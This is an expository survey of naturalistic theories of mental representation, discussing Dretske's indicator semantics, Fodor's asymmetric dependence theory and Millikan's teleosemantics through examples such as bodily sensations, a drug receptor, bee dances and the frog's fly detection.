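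His solution, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off an effect, and a *structuring cause* is the reason the trigger has that effect. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and program are the structuring causes. Dretske concedes that only the physical properties of a brain state trigger a movement, but he argues that what the state indicates can be a structuring cause.

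Rupert uses the example of a person in a barn to show how a state can acquire the function of indicating something and still be wrong. Suppose a certain brain state occurs 20 times while this person is learning, 5 times because of a cow and 15 times because of a horse seen in bad light. Each time, the person fetches the milking stool. Only the 5 trips made for cows end in milk, so only they strengthen the link between the brain state and the movement. Learning in this way *recruits* the state to control the movement, and the state acquires the function of indicating cows. Horses caused the state three times as often, but they didn't contribute to its recruitment. When a horse later causes the state and the person fetches the stool, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

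Dretske's theory improves on the appeal to frequency. Horses caused the state most often, but the theory still gives it the content *cow*, for a reason that doesn't depend on what anyone takes the state to mean. The theory also explains why the person fetches a stool and not a saddle.

Reinforcement can separate only causes that occur on different occasions. Light from a cow reached the person's eye on all 5 successful trips, so the record of success doesn't show whether learning recruited the state to indicate cows or cow-like patterns of light. Dretske can reply that the milk comes from the cow. But then the content comes from what made the movement succeed, and indication contributes less to it. That comes close to Ruth Millikan's theory, which starts from what the users of a signal need.

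The word "indicating" also raises a problem. Since horses could produce the state all along, it never strictly indicated a cow, and it is hard to see how it could acquire the function of doing something it had never done. One reply is that the state is recruited under sheltered conditions, with only cows about. An early version of the theory, in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), tied a structure's content to the information that learning developed it to carry. But a horse would have produced the state even then, had one wandered in, and it is unclear why the absence of horses should count as a channel condition. The alternative is to accept that a weaker correlation is enough for recruitment, but then the demand for certainty plays no role. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) concludes that Dretske's way of combining correlation with function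 in this book doesn't produce representation, though its failure points towards a better theory.

Lynne Rudder Baker charged the theory with circularity. One way to put the worry is that recruitment is supposed to give a state its content, so the content can't also explain the recruitment. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, thinks the theory survives the charge. Dretske can say that the state's earlier connection with cows explains the recruitment and then becomes the state's content. That avoids the circle, but strictly the earlier connection explains why the person fetches the stool, and the content counts as explaining it only because that connection became the content.

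Dretske continued to hold that only learning yields content that explains what an individual does. Natural selection can explain why the surviving moths are ones that dive when they hear a bat. In his view, it doesn't explain why a particular moth dives, because the moth's genes wired it to dive and nothing its internal states indicated ever changed that wiring.

### Functions from evolution and functions from learning

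In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske calls a representation *systemic* if evolution gave the system its function, and *acquired* if learning did. He identifies experiences with systemic representations and thoughts with acquired ones. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, gives the example of a child who sees a tree for the first time. The child has the same experience as an adult looking from the same spot, but only the adult believes that the thing is a tree.

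Learning resembles calibrating an instrument. The pointer of a speedometer with a blank dial varies with the car's speed and so carries information about it, but a driver can't do much with that information until somebody marks the dial. For Dretske, only systemic representations that learning could calibrate in this way are experiences. Skokowski's example of a representation that doesn't meet this condition is an early stage of vision that registers where brightness changes sharply. It may carry information, but nobody can form beliefs based on it, and there is nothing it is like to have it.

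Because functions depend on history, so does content. McIntyre quotes Dretske as accepting that, of two physically indistinguishable brains, only one might be the seat of thought and experience. Many people find this incredible, since it means that an exact duplicate of a person, assembled by chance a moment ago, would feel no pain. Dretske replies that indistinguishable photographs can be pictures of different people if the people are twins. This shows that content can depend on something outside the vehicle, but it does less to make it believable that the duplicate would feel no pain.

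A function acquired from past success also makes some errors impossible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, asks us to suppose that nothing is really coloured. Our colour experiences would then misrepresent things in the same way every time. Dretske's theory can hardly allow this, since no state could have acquired the function of indicating colours that never existed.

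### Pain and hunger

Dretske applied this account to bodily sensations. A pain represents damage or disturbance in some part of the body, and hunger represents the body's need of food. The representing state is in the brain, and the condition it represents is usually somewhere else. An infant can be hungry without having the concept of hunger, because experiences, unlike beliefs, don't require concepts.

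Dretske's account can explain pain in a phantom foot as an error. In *Experience as Representation*, he describes a faulty radar that shows an aircraft approaching from the east when there isn't one. The blip has content, though there is no object it is about. Pain in a missing foot similarly represents damage where there is no foot, and nothing in the brain or the stump need have the property the person feels.

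The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes this view as popular but disputed. Colin McGinn, quoted in *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, denies that pains represent anything, because he thinks we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but not a pain from what it is a pain of. Aydede (2009) argues that feeling pain is not perceiving damage, given what perception requires and how it connects with our concepts. Ordinary speech gives this some support. Someone who says they see a red apple withdraws the claim if there turns out to be no apple, but a patient whose dentist finds nothing wrong with a tooth doesn't withdraw the claim that it hurt.

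Dretske can accept the patient's report, because the experience did occur even though there was no damage. He can't easily accept that the word "pain" applies to the damage in the way "red" applies to the apple, but his theory doesn't require this. It concerns what the state represents, and people may use "pain" to name the state rather than the damage it represents.

McIntyre borrows a different difficulty from Berkeley. The same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, so two different feelings seem to represent one temperature. But the hands also differ in temperature, and each feeling may represent the condition of the hand as well as that of the water. Dretske gives a similar reply about things we can both see and hear overhead, suggesting that the two experiences may differ because of what else they represent. This reply works well here, though a theorist who can always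 propose further content is hard to refute.

### Indicating as a job and as a by-product

Dretske's theory can explain why sunburned skin doesn't represent ultraviolet light, whereas Damasio's definition excluded the skin only because of where it is. The redness indicates ultraviolet light, but only as a by-product of the skin's response to injury, and evolution didn't select it for doing so. Doctors sometimes shine an ultraviolet lamp on a small patch of skin to find out what dose reddens it. The patch then represents the patient's sensitivity, but it gets this function from the doctors, just as the gauge gets its function from people.

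Similarly, the racing heart's function is to supply the muscles with blood, and it would do that just as well if nothing in the body registered it. So it does not represent the snake or the danger. A brain state can represent the heart if its function is to indicate heart rate. If a state that indicates a racing heart occurs while the heart is calm, as in Damasio's as-if loop, it is wrong. But if its function is to indicate danger, as Prinz holds for emotions, a calm heart does not make it wrong.

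Insulin is a harder case. On Neander's principle, selection for one thing by means of another is selection for both. So even if insulin's function is to make cells take up sugar, and its rise and fall with blood sugar is the means, it was selected for that rise and fall too. Insulin would then represent high blood sugar, and a drug that releases it at the wrong time would cause a misrepresentation. Dretske's later conditions give some reason to resist this conclusion. As McIntyre summarises them, the information must be available for further use, so that the system can integrate it into higher-order responses to its surroundings. Muscle cells respond to insulin in a few fixed ways. The definition leaves open whether that is too few, which is a matter of degree.

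The toothache represents damage, and it misrepresents when it seems to come from a healthy neighbouring tooth or when the problem is actually in the heart. Most people would say this, but Damasio's definition couldn't give this result.

On Dretske's 1995 theory, the visual experience in the snake example represents properties such as shape, colour and position, while the thought that the thing is a snake is an acquired representation. Someone who jumps back from a hose may therefore have an accurate experience of something long and coiled, but a false belief that it is a snake. The mistake is then in the judgment. Dretske had treated a similar case the same way in 1984, when he described a person who sees a bush, takes it for a crouching animal and flees. This account is less convincing when someone jumps before they have had time to judge.

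### Do the artery's pressure sensors represent?

The nerve endings in the artery wall pass Dretske's test for representation better than any of the other doubtful cases. The heart and the skin have other functions, but these nerve endings help the body only by firing in step with blood pressure, so that the brainstem can correct it. If evolution gave anything the function of indicating, it gave these nerve endings the function of indicating blood pressure.

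What they represent is less clear, for the same reason as with the bacteria. When a finger on the neck sets them off, they misrepresent blood pressure if their function is to indicate pressure, but they are correct if their function is to indicate stretch. The neck and the chest both have such sensors, so a brainstem state that either group can cause might represent blood pressure, or it might represent *stretch in the neck or in the chest*. The sensors also adapt, gradually returning towards their ordinary firing rate when blood pressure stays high. They then misrepresent the pressure but may correctly represent how it has changed.

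Dretske can accept that these sensors represent something and still deny that they are part of a mind, because he never claimed that all representation is mental. Doorbells and tachometers represent things on his definition, and in 1984 he conceded that more might be necessary to distinguish a cognitive system from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart and blood vessels without our attention. The sensors are a counterexample only for someone who is sure that they represent nothing. But his condition is then sufficient for representation but not for *mental* representation, which needs a further condition.

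Dretske's 1988 account doesn't count the states of the body's blood pressure sensors as mental representations. No learning recruited the sensors, so what they indicate doesn't explain behaviour in the way a reason does. But learning didn't recruit a newborn's pain either, so the account would exclude that too. His 1995 account includes the pain, because learning can later build beliefs on it, and seems to exclude the sensors, because nobody forms beliefs about their blood pressure by consulting them. *The autonomic nervous system and Dretske on phenomenal consciousness* disputes this, arguing that the autonomic system meets Dretske's conditions for conscious experience although it plainly isn't conscious.

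Much depends on whether learning *could* calibrate these sensors' signals. Suppose someone practised with a monitor until they could judge their own blood pressure without it, using only these sensors. The signals would then have been open to calibration from the start, so by Dretske's rule they might already count as experiences in people who have never felt them. If he requires actual calibration, his rule again excludes the newborn's pain.

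Rupert counts a state as a mental representation only if it helps to guide intelligent behaviour, as part of a system with distinctively cognitive processes such as certain kinds of learning. The blood-pressure sensors don't meet this condition, because keeping blood pressure steady isn't intelligent behaviour, but a newborn's pain may meet it. However, applying this condition requires an independent account of which behaviour is intelligent and which processes are cognitive, and a definition of indication can't provide that.

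## Fodor on laws, error and asymmetric dependence

Dretske explains how a state can misrepresent by appealing to its past. Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection could determine what a state means, and looked instead for a condition about present facts. He held that people think in a *language of thought*, or Mentalese, whose symbols are physical events in the brain. He asked what makes a simple symbol of this language mean *dog*. Philosophers often write such symbols in capitals, so DOG is the brain event, whatever pattern of firing that turns out to be.

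*Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* describes the theory as an attempt to refute Brentano's view that physical states cannot have meaning. One possible case is enough to refute that view, so Fodor had to describe physical circumstances in which a symbol would mean *dog*, but he did not have to show that human brains are in those circumstances. Cohen quotes him as setting out to show only that a symbol "would mean such and such if so and so were to be the case."

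With this modest aim, he can set aside some hard cases. Addition, for example, is an abstract object and causes nothing, so no causal theory can explain how anyone thinks about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually reply that symbols for abstract objects get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their relations to other symbols.

Even with this aim, any meaningless state that meets the theory's conditions is a counterexample, and Fodor can't avoid counterexamples by choosing conditions that nothing could meet. Being a round square is sufficient for meaning *dog*, but only because there can't be any round squares. *Has content been naturalized?* explains that he also wanted the conditions to be *atomistic*, so that a thinker could have one state with content without having any others. He therefore could not use DOG's relation to CAT to explain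 why DOG means *dog*.

### The four conditions

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the version of 1990. Applied to dogs, it says that DOG means *dog* if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause DOGs;
2. dogs have actually caused some DOGs;
3. other things have actually caused some DOGs;
4. wherever something else causes DOGs, its doing so depends on dogs' causing them, and dogs' causing them does not depend on it.

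The law that dogs cause tokens of the mental symbol DOG need not be strict. In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam compares it to a geologist's rule that one layer of rock lies below another, other things being equal. If a dog in a dark room fails to cause a DOG token, that does not count against the law.

By calling meaning *robust*, Fodor meant that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. A fox, a leash or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can each cause a DOG, and it still means *dog*. His theory builds this in by requiring that things other than dogs cause some DOGs. Without this requirement, nearly anything with a lawful cause might count as having meaning, and Fodor wanted to avoid *pansemanticism*, his name for the view that everything means something.

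The last condition is *asymmetric dependence*, and the theory relies on it most. One law depends asymmetrically on another if it would fail without the other, but the other would still hold without it. Fodor adds that the dependence must hold at a single time, so if dogs stopped causing DOGs at noon, foxes would have to stop causing them at noon too.

### A fox at dusk

Suppose someone sees a fox at dusk and takes it for a dog. The fox causes a DOG because it looks like a dog. If the look of a dog no longer led to DOG, neither dogs nor foxes would cause it. But if the person learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still cause it. So the link from foxes depends on the link from dogs, but not the reverse. DOG therefore means *dog*, and the person has made a mistake.

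The theory also deals with the disjunction problem. There is a law that dogs or foxes cause DOGs, but it too depends on the law that dogs cause DOGs, so DOG doesn't mean *dog or fox*. The frequency of each cause doesn't matter, so someone who lives among foxes and rarely meets a dog can be wrong most of the time when applying DOG, which no theory based on the most common cause could allow.

Robert Cummins (1989) argues in *Covariance II* that this result depends on choosing the right way to break each link. His example uses mice and shrews, but the same point applies here.

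| Change | Do dogs still cause DOG? | Do foxes? |
|---|---|---|
| The look of a dog no longer leads to DOG | No | No |
| The person learns to tell foxes from dogs | Yes | No |
| A disease changes how dogs look | No | Yes |

Fodor needs the top row when he asks what would happen if dogs didn't cause DOGs. In the bottom row dogs don't cause them either, but foxes still do, so the link from foxes no longer seems to depend on anything. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against using a different rule for each question, but he doubts that a theory that must be applied so carefully still explains why DOG means *dog*.

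Fodor's answer to a related objection doesn't help here. Ned Block had pointed out that the letters "cow" might have meant *tree*, in which case trees, not cows, would cause people to write them. According to Mariano, Fodor replied that Block had made two changes, cutting the link from cows and adding one from trees. With all else equal, cutting the link from cows leaves nothing to cause the word. But the disease that disfigures dogs is only one change and adds no new link.

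A better defence would allow only changes in the thinker. That rules out the bottom row, because the disease changes dogs. Only a strange rewiring would make someone stop responding to dogs while still responding to foxes that look just like them.

### A receptor and a drug

We can test the same rule on something that isn't a thought. Adrenaline relaxes the muscle around the airways by binding to a receptor on the muscle cells, and the asthma drug salbutamol binds to the same receptor. Real binding is complicated, so imagine a simpler receptor with a pocket that holds a molecule at certain points. The natural hormone activates the receptor by binding at three of these points. To activate it, the drug must bind at the same three points and a fourth.

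Spoiling any of the three shared points stops both molecules from working, but spoiling the fourth stops only the drug. So any change to the receptor that would end the hormone's effect would also end the drug's, but not the other way round. It is also a law that the hormone activates the receptor, and both molecules have actually activated it, so all four conditions hold. On Fodor's theory, the activated receptor therefore means *hormone*, and when the patient takes the drug, it misrepresents the drug as the hormone.

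That seems absurd. If the hormone needed four points and the drug only three of them, the dependence would run the other way and the receptor would mean the drug. If each needed a point that the other didn't, neither effect would depend on the other and the theory would assign no content. It is hard to believe that whether a receptor represents something depends on such details. Before chemists made the drug, moreover, nothing but the hormone activated the receptor, so the robustness condition failed. The first dose would have met this last condition and so, according to the theory, given the receptor its content.

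Fodor himself raised the nearest published case. Food makes one of Pavlov's dogs salivate, and after training a bell does too. The bell works only because food did, yet nobody thinks that salivation means *food*. Fodor excludes this case by requiring the dependence to hold at a single time, and the bell needed the food only during training. The receptor meets this requirement, because both effects disappear as soon as a shared point is lost.

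Other critics have looked for similar cases. Cohen reports that in 1994 Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa offered cases where the theory assigns the wrong content and others where it assigns content when there should be none. In *Robustness without asymmetry* (1992), Manfredi and Summerfield also argue that Fodor fails to provide conditions that are both sufficient and naturalistic.

Fodor could accept that the receptor represents the hormone, but he wanted to stop well short of pansemanticism, and cells are full of receptors that drugs can activate.

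Another option is to say that the theory was only ever about symbols of Mentalese, and a receptor is not one of these. This is faithful to how Fodor introduced the theory, but it leaves the status question unanswered.

The strongest reply is that both molecules activate the receptor only by closing its pocket around them, so both effects depend on that event. If the receptor means anything, it means *my pocket has closed*. Since nothing activates it without closing the pocket, the robustness condition fails and the receptor means nothing. But a fox and a dog also act on the brain through nearer events, such as activity in the retina, and Fodor can't accept that DOG means those events instead of dogs.

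### Nearer links and stray causes

Suppose for simplicity that dogs cause DOGs through a single pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped causing DOGs, dogs would stop causing them too. But if dogs looked different and no longer produced the pattern, the pattern would still cause DOGs. So the link from dogs depends asymmetrically on the link from the pattern. On Fodor's account, DOG therefore means the pattern, which is the distality problem again.

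In reality dogs produce countless patterns, as well as barks and smells. This lets Fodor distinguish the thought from the receptor, which can be activated in only one way. No single pattern is essential to DOG, because if one stopped working the others would still activate it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this may only replace one problem with another. The theory requires each pattern's link to DOG to depend on the link from dogs, but each would survive the loss of that link. There may be no basic law at all. *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) challenges Fodor's two reasons for denying that his symbols mean the nearer stimulation.

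Restricting the changes to the thinker doesn't settle this either. Dogs could then stop causing DOG only if the thinker stopped responding to the patterns, one by one or all together. On that rule, neither the patterns nor the dogs look more basic.

Causes inside the skull raise a different difficulty. A hallucinogen or an electrode could trigger the neural firing that makes up DOG without relying on any connection with dogs. If such possible causes count, the dependence condition fails for almost every thought anyone has. Fodor's wording partly avoids this problem, since it concerns only things that *actually* cause DOGs, and most people never have an electrode in their brain. But a patient whose surgeon did once trigger DOG that way would no longer meet the conditions, although the patient's thoughts about dogs would presumably go on as before. This doesn't refute the claim that the conditions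 are sufficient, but it does suggest that they aren't what gives the patient's thoughts their content, which makes it doubtful that they give anyone else's thoughts their content.

Asymmetric dependence also cannot distinguish contents whose objects necessarily occur together. Wherever there is a dog, for example, there is necessarily an undetached part of a dog. So there is no possible situation in which one causes DOGs and the other doesn't, and neither link can depend asymmetrically on the other. Cohen notes that Fodor later used the inferences a thinker draws between thoughts to separate such contents.

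### What holds the dependence in place?

On Fodor's account, foxes can cause a certain brain event only because dogs can, and this dependence is supposed to explain why the event means *dog*. The account would therefore be circular if it explained the dependence by saying that the event means *dog* and that people mistake foxes for dogs.

Cummins uses a story to argue that a symbol can have its meaning without asymmetric dependence. Children in a tribe learn to catch mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, which they can't tell from mice. They train only in order to catch mice, but without shrews they would have no symbol for mice. Cummins concludes that neither the symbol's connection to mice nor its connection to shrews is more basic, yet the symbol means *mouse*. Fodor replies that only the child's present dispositions matter, not how the child acquired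 them. This is consistent with the rest of his theory, though a child who can't tell the animals apart seems to have the same disposition towards both.

Putnam finds the same dependence on meaning in how people judge the theory's counterfactual claims. Both real soldiers and impostors cause people to say "soldier". If impostors never did, that might be because people had become infallible at spotting them, but more likely because the word meant something else. In that case real soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either, so each causal link would depend on the other. Ruling this out by saying that the word keeps its meaning would assume what the theory has to explain. *Mentalese semantics and the naturalized mind* (2004) likewise concludes that Fodor's theory presupposes the phenomenon it is meant to account for.

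Fodor answers that the theory requires only that the dependence holds, whatever mechanism sustains it, and that its conditions can be stated without mentioning meaning. He sometimes treats the dependence as basic, with nothing further to explain it. Cummins compares this with identifying caloric, the imaginary fluid once thought to make things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain what heat is.

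The charge of circularity is weakest for lookalikes. Foxes cause DOGs because they reflect light much as dogs do, and that explanation doesn't use the notion of meaning. The charge is stronger for the question about Fido, which causes a DOG only in someone who understands it. The receptor's dependence, by contrast, can be explained completely by chemistry. If a dependence with a purely physical explanation were enough for meaning, the receptor should be among the clearest examples.

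### Why paramecia don't have mental representations

Fodor had already given a separate answer to the status question in his 1986 paper *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the objection Fodor's paper was meant to answer. If representations best explain people's behaviour, what stops us from ascribing them to ever simpler things, down to paper clips?

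Fodor's answer depends on a distinction between properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light, and properties that do not, which he calls *nonnomic*. Being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic, since a crumpled shirt falls to the floor because of its weight and no law applies to crumpled shirts as such. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

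1. People sometimes do things because what they see is a crumpled shirt. They iron it, for instance.
2. Being a crumpled shirt figures in no law, so no law connects that property directly with ironing.
3. Something else must connect them. The person represents the thing as a crumpled shirt, and a law can connect *that* state, along with the person's other states, to ironing.
4. A paramecium, a single-celled animal that swims away from bright light, responds only to properties that do figure in laws. The same is true of a thermostat. Neither needs representations.

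Fodor calls selective response to properties that do not figure in laws, such as being a crumpled shirt, "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve." The shirt's lawful properties, such as how it reflects light, act on a person's senses, and the person infers from the resulting states that it is a crumpled shirt.

Campbell objects that, on this account, the explanation doesn't need the shirt to be a shirt. Light from the shirt causes sensory states, which cause a further state, which causes the ironing, and every step follows from lawful properties. Fodor can reply that crumpled shirts reflect light in endlessly different ways, and that the occasions on which the person gets out the iron have only the presence of a crumpled shirt in common. That pattern does seem to need explaining. But suppose a man calls for help whenever he sees a road accident, and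 is also fooled by film stunts. His calls match accidents fairly well but match *accidents or stunts* perfectly, so we can say he is responding to accidents only if we already know what he takes himself to be seeing.

The paramecium raises the same problem. The brightest light it meets usually comes from the sun, so one could say that it avoids the sun and mistakes lamps for it. Being the sun figures in no law, since another star of the same mass and output would have the same effects. Fodor offers some signs that a creature really is responding to such a property: it may say what it sees, many different stimuli may lead to the same behaviour, or other creatures may respond differently in the same circumstances. The paramecium shows none of these signs. Campbell accepts that they separate paramecia from people, but argues that we cannot check how reliable they are without already knowing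 which creatures represent. Silvers also thinks counterexamples leave the argument inconclusive.

The two theories are also hard to combine. In 1986 Fodor claimed that there are no laws about crumpled shirts, but his 1990 conditions require a law that crumpled shirts cause the symbol for them. He was later willing to count even being a crumpled shirt as a lawful property. This removes the conflict, but it also takes away the example that was supposed to distinguish people from paramecia.

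Taken on its own, the 1986 test gives the expected result that organs and glands fail. The pancreas responds to sugar concentration, the artery wall to stretch, and the receptor to molecular shape, and all of these properties figure in laws. But Fodor proposed the test for whole organisms. Passing it shows that a person has some representational states, but not which ones. To apply the test to the pancreas, one has to treat the pancreas as if it were a small organism.

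### The six bodily events

The table shows how the 1990 conditions apply to each event and whether the body part involved responds to anything that does not appear in any law.

| Event | 1990 conditions | 1986 test, applied to the part |
|---|---|---|
| Skin reddens | Not met: a slap reddens skin whether or not ultraviolet light does | Fails |
| Pancreas releases insulin | Not met: some drugs act on the beta cell without relying on its response to sugar | Fails |
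| Pressure sensors fire | Not met if only stretch sets them off | Fails |
| Tooth hurts | Probably not met: a heart attack could hurt the jaw even if tooth damage never did | Unclear |
| Heart races at a snake | Not met: exercise and caffeine speed it up independently | Fails |
| Snake causes a visual state | Met, with the content *snake*, if nearer links don't count | Passes, if being a snake figures in no law |

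Fodor's conditions handle the skin and the racing heart well without appealing to functions or a history of selection. They also give a plausible answer for the pressure sensors, but for a strange reason. Under these conditions, if a chemical also made the sensors fire, but only because they respond to stretch, the sensors would begin to represent stretch. They would gain content by becoming more prone to error.

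The 1986 test explains why a racing heart can seem to be about something. A person's heart may race at an eviction notice. No law covers eviction notices as such, so on Fodor's view the person must be representing the paper as an eviction notice. But that representation is in the brain, and the heart responds only to the nerve signals and adrenaline that result.

Toothache fits neither theory well. Damage, pressure and a heart attack can each cause the pain independently, so the 1990 conditions don't give it the content *damage to this tooth*. The nerve endings respond to pressure, heat and chemicals, all of which figure in laws, so these responses don't pass the 1986 test. An adult can at least describe the toothache and call the dentist, but a newborn in pain responds to nothing that would pass that test. If the test is right, either the newborn represents nothing or its pain must count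 as representing for some other reason.

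## Millikan on signals between a producer and a consumer

Ruth Millikan's theory of content, first published in 1984, begins with a state's effects. Pain, for example, makes a newborn cry and pull a hurt foot away, even though the newborn has learned almost nothing and can't say what it feels. In Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what the state has to correspond to for the systems that act on it to help the organism. In Dretske's theory, content depends on what the state indicates, and in Fodor's, on what would cause it.

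### Proper functions

Millikan needs a notion of function that allows for failure. A thing's *proper function* is the effect that earlier things of its type had and that explains why natural selection favoured them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is a proper function of the heart and the noise is a by-product.

A heart has this function because of what earlier hearts did, so it keeps the function even when it stops beating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if damage has left it unable to. If a function were only something a thing can do now, the damaged gland would have lost its function, and nobody could say it was failing.

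A thing can also have a function that things of its type rarely perform. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the standard example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Fertilising eggs is still their function, because it explains why sperm exist.

Something new can have a proper function. A chameleon on an unusual branch may turn a shade that no chameleon has turned before. That shade still has the function of hiding the animal there, because selection favoured the mechanism that matches a chameleon's colour to its background. Millikan calls such functions *derived*. Without derived functions, a theory based on selection could assign content only to states that had often occurred before, and so could not account for the new thoughts people have every day.

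### From function to content

Millikan's account of what a signal represents has five steps.

1. One system, the *producer*, makes a signal.
2. Another system, the *consumer*, acts on the signal, and acts differently on different signals.
3. Natural selection or learning shaped the two to work together.
4. On some past occasions the consumer's action brought a benefit, and those benefits explain why consumers of this kind still exist.
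5. The signal represents the condition that had to hold on those occasions for the usual explanation of the benefit to apply.

"Usual" here refers to the way the consumer brought about its benefits on the occasions that kept its kind in existence. These occasions may be rare, so the usual way need not be the most frequent. Millikan marks this sense by capitalizing "Normal".

One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Other beavers then dive. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Diving has saved beavers' lives when danger was nearby and wasted energy when it wasn't. So a splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash. For example, a splash by the dam at 6.10 represents danger by the dam at 6.10. A *mapping rule* of this kind pairs each possible signal with a condition in the world. If a beaver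 slaps the water at a harmless canoe, the splash is false, even though the others still dive.

The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements. In a sense the consumer interprets the signal, but by acting rather than by forming a further thought. Papineau argues that this stops the regress of interpreters.

The honeybee's dance has a richer mapping rule. A bee that has found nectar dances inside the hive, and other bees fly out to find it. The angle between the dance and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the duration of the "waggle run" corresponds to the distance. Suppose each second of waggling corresponds to one kilometre. A dance of 1.5 seconds at 40 degrees to the right of vertical represents nectar 1.5 kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. If the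 sun is due south, the other bees should fly on a compass bearing of 220 degrees. An equally long dance 10 degrees further to the right represents nectar on a bearing of 230 degrees from the hive, about 260 metres from the first location.

The rule covers dances that no bee has performed. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, supposes that by chance no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees. Such a dance would still represent nectar at 84 degrees to the sun. Millikan sees this as the same kind of ability that lets people make new sentences out of old words.

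Millikan treats the mapping as the basic relation between representations and the world, and adds function to explain error. Shea argues that function alone fixes content, because mappings are too easy to find. Three dances can be paired one-to-one with three places in six ways. Even an orderly mapping may be the wrong one. A rule that swapped left and right would preserve the size of every angle between dances, but would pair the dance in the example with a place nearly two kilometres from the nectar. The only thing that favours the actual rule is that bees found nectar when dances fitted it.

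The idea of a family of signals does help to exclude some conditions of the bees' past success from a dance's content, such as the oxygen and gravity they needed to reach the nectar. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains that a condition counts as content only if it differs from one signal in the family to another. The need for oxygen is the same for every dance, so no dance represents oxygen.

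### Right often enough to pay

For Dretske, a state indicates danger only if danger is certain given the state. Millikan requires only that a signal corresponded to danger often enough for its consumers to benefit. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have a call for eagles that makes other monkeys look up. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls. If 5 calls in 100 are for real eagles, each response lowers fitness by one unit, and each escape from an eagle raises it by 200, then responding to 100 calls loses 100 units and gains 1,000. Responding is beneficial overall as long as more than one call in 200 is for an eagle.

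On Millikan's theory, the call represents an eagle, and 95 of the 100 calls are false. Looking up at a cloud never benefited a monkey, so clouds don't help explain why monkeys respond to the call. On Dretske's strict definition, the call would indicate only *eagle, cloud or aeroplane*. Dretske also had trouble explaining how a brain state that horses could always produce might acquire the function of indicating cows. Millikan avoids this problem because her theory doesn't require a time when the signal made cows certain, or a list of channel conditions.

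Some critics object that natural selection favours beliefs that lead to success, whether or not they are true. A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way, so its false belief gets it a drink. Papineau replies that the monkey was lucky, because the belief did not perform its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

A false belief that regularly helps is harder to explain. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and that this has the biological function of keeping them enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions. It raises people's spirits, which it can do even when false, and it guides them towards what they want, which usually requires it to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money needs to be popular to win. In his view only the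 guiding function fixes content, because on his theory guiding behaviour is what makes a state a representation. A state's benefits alone therefore don't determine its content.

### What a frog's brain represents

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its view. Its visual system produces a signal, and the system that aims the tongue consumes it. Most such things around the frog are flies, but a passing pellet can also cause the signal. The signal could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

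Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". If the small dark moving things near frogs are flies, a frog that snaps at one snaps at the other, and either description explains why frogs with this visual system survived. The difficulty remains even if some of the things are not flies. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows this with an imaginary creature that grabs round orange things, most of which are peaches.

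The frog's case works the same way. Suppose that out of 100 snaps, 80 catch a fly, which adds one unit of fitness, and 20 catch a speck of dirt, which subtracts a tenth of a unit. If the visual system is a fly detector, its 80 hits add 80 units and its 20 false alarms subtract 2. If it is a detector of small dark things, all 100 snaps are hits, and each adds 0.78 units on average. The total is 78 units under both descriptions, and only the total affects which frogs survive.

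Millikan answers that the content depends on what the consumer needed, which was food. Small, dark bits of dirt never nourished a frog. Neither did light at the eye, so her answer also deals with the distality problem. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, accepts the point about light but thinks several properties of the prey are still candidates for the content. Prey also has to be small enough and free of poison, and these facts help explain why catching it was useful.

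The list of such properties could grow absurdly long. A fly doesn't benefit a frog if it carries a disease, or if a crow is standing nearby, so the signal might represent *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the visual system can't have the function of matching its signals to such a condition, because nothing that reaches the eye carries information about it. According to Bergman, Martínez argues that producers can detect such conditions in the sense the theory requires. The presence of a small dark moving thing does at least make healthy food more likely.

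Papineau tries to shorten the list by asking which job belongs to the tongue-aiming system alone. Other systems swallow and digest, so he concludes that this system's own job is to catch flying insects, and that the signal represents flying insects. But Bergman points out that no other system in the frog keeps out poisonous insects, so its job seems to be catching *harmless* insects.

Karen Neander's rival answer starts with the producer. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion, but not to whether the object is nutritious. So on her account the signal represents a small dark moving thing, and a healthy frog makes no error when it snaps at a pellet, though a frog with brain damage does when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

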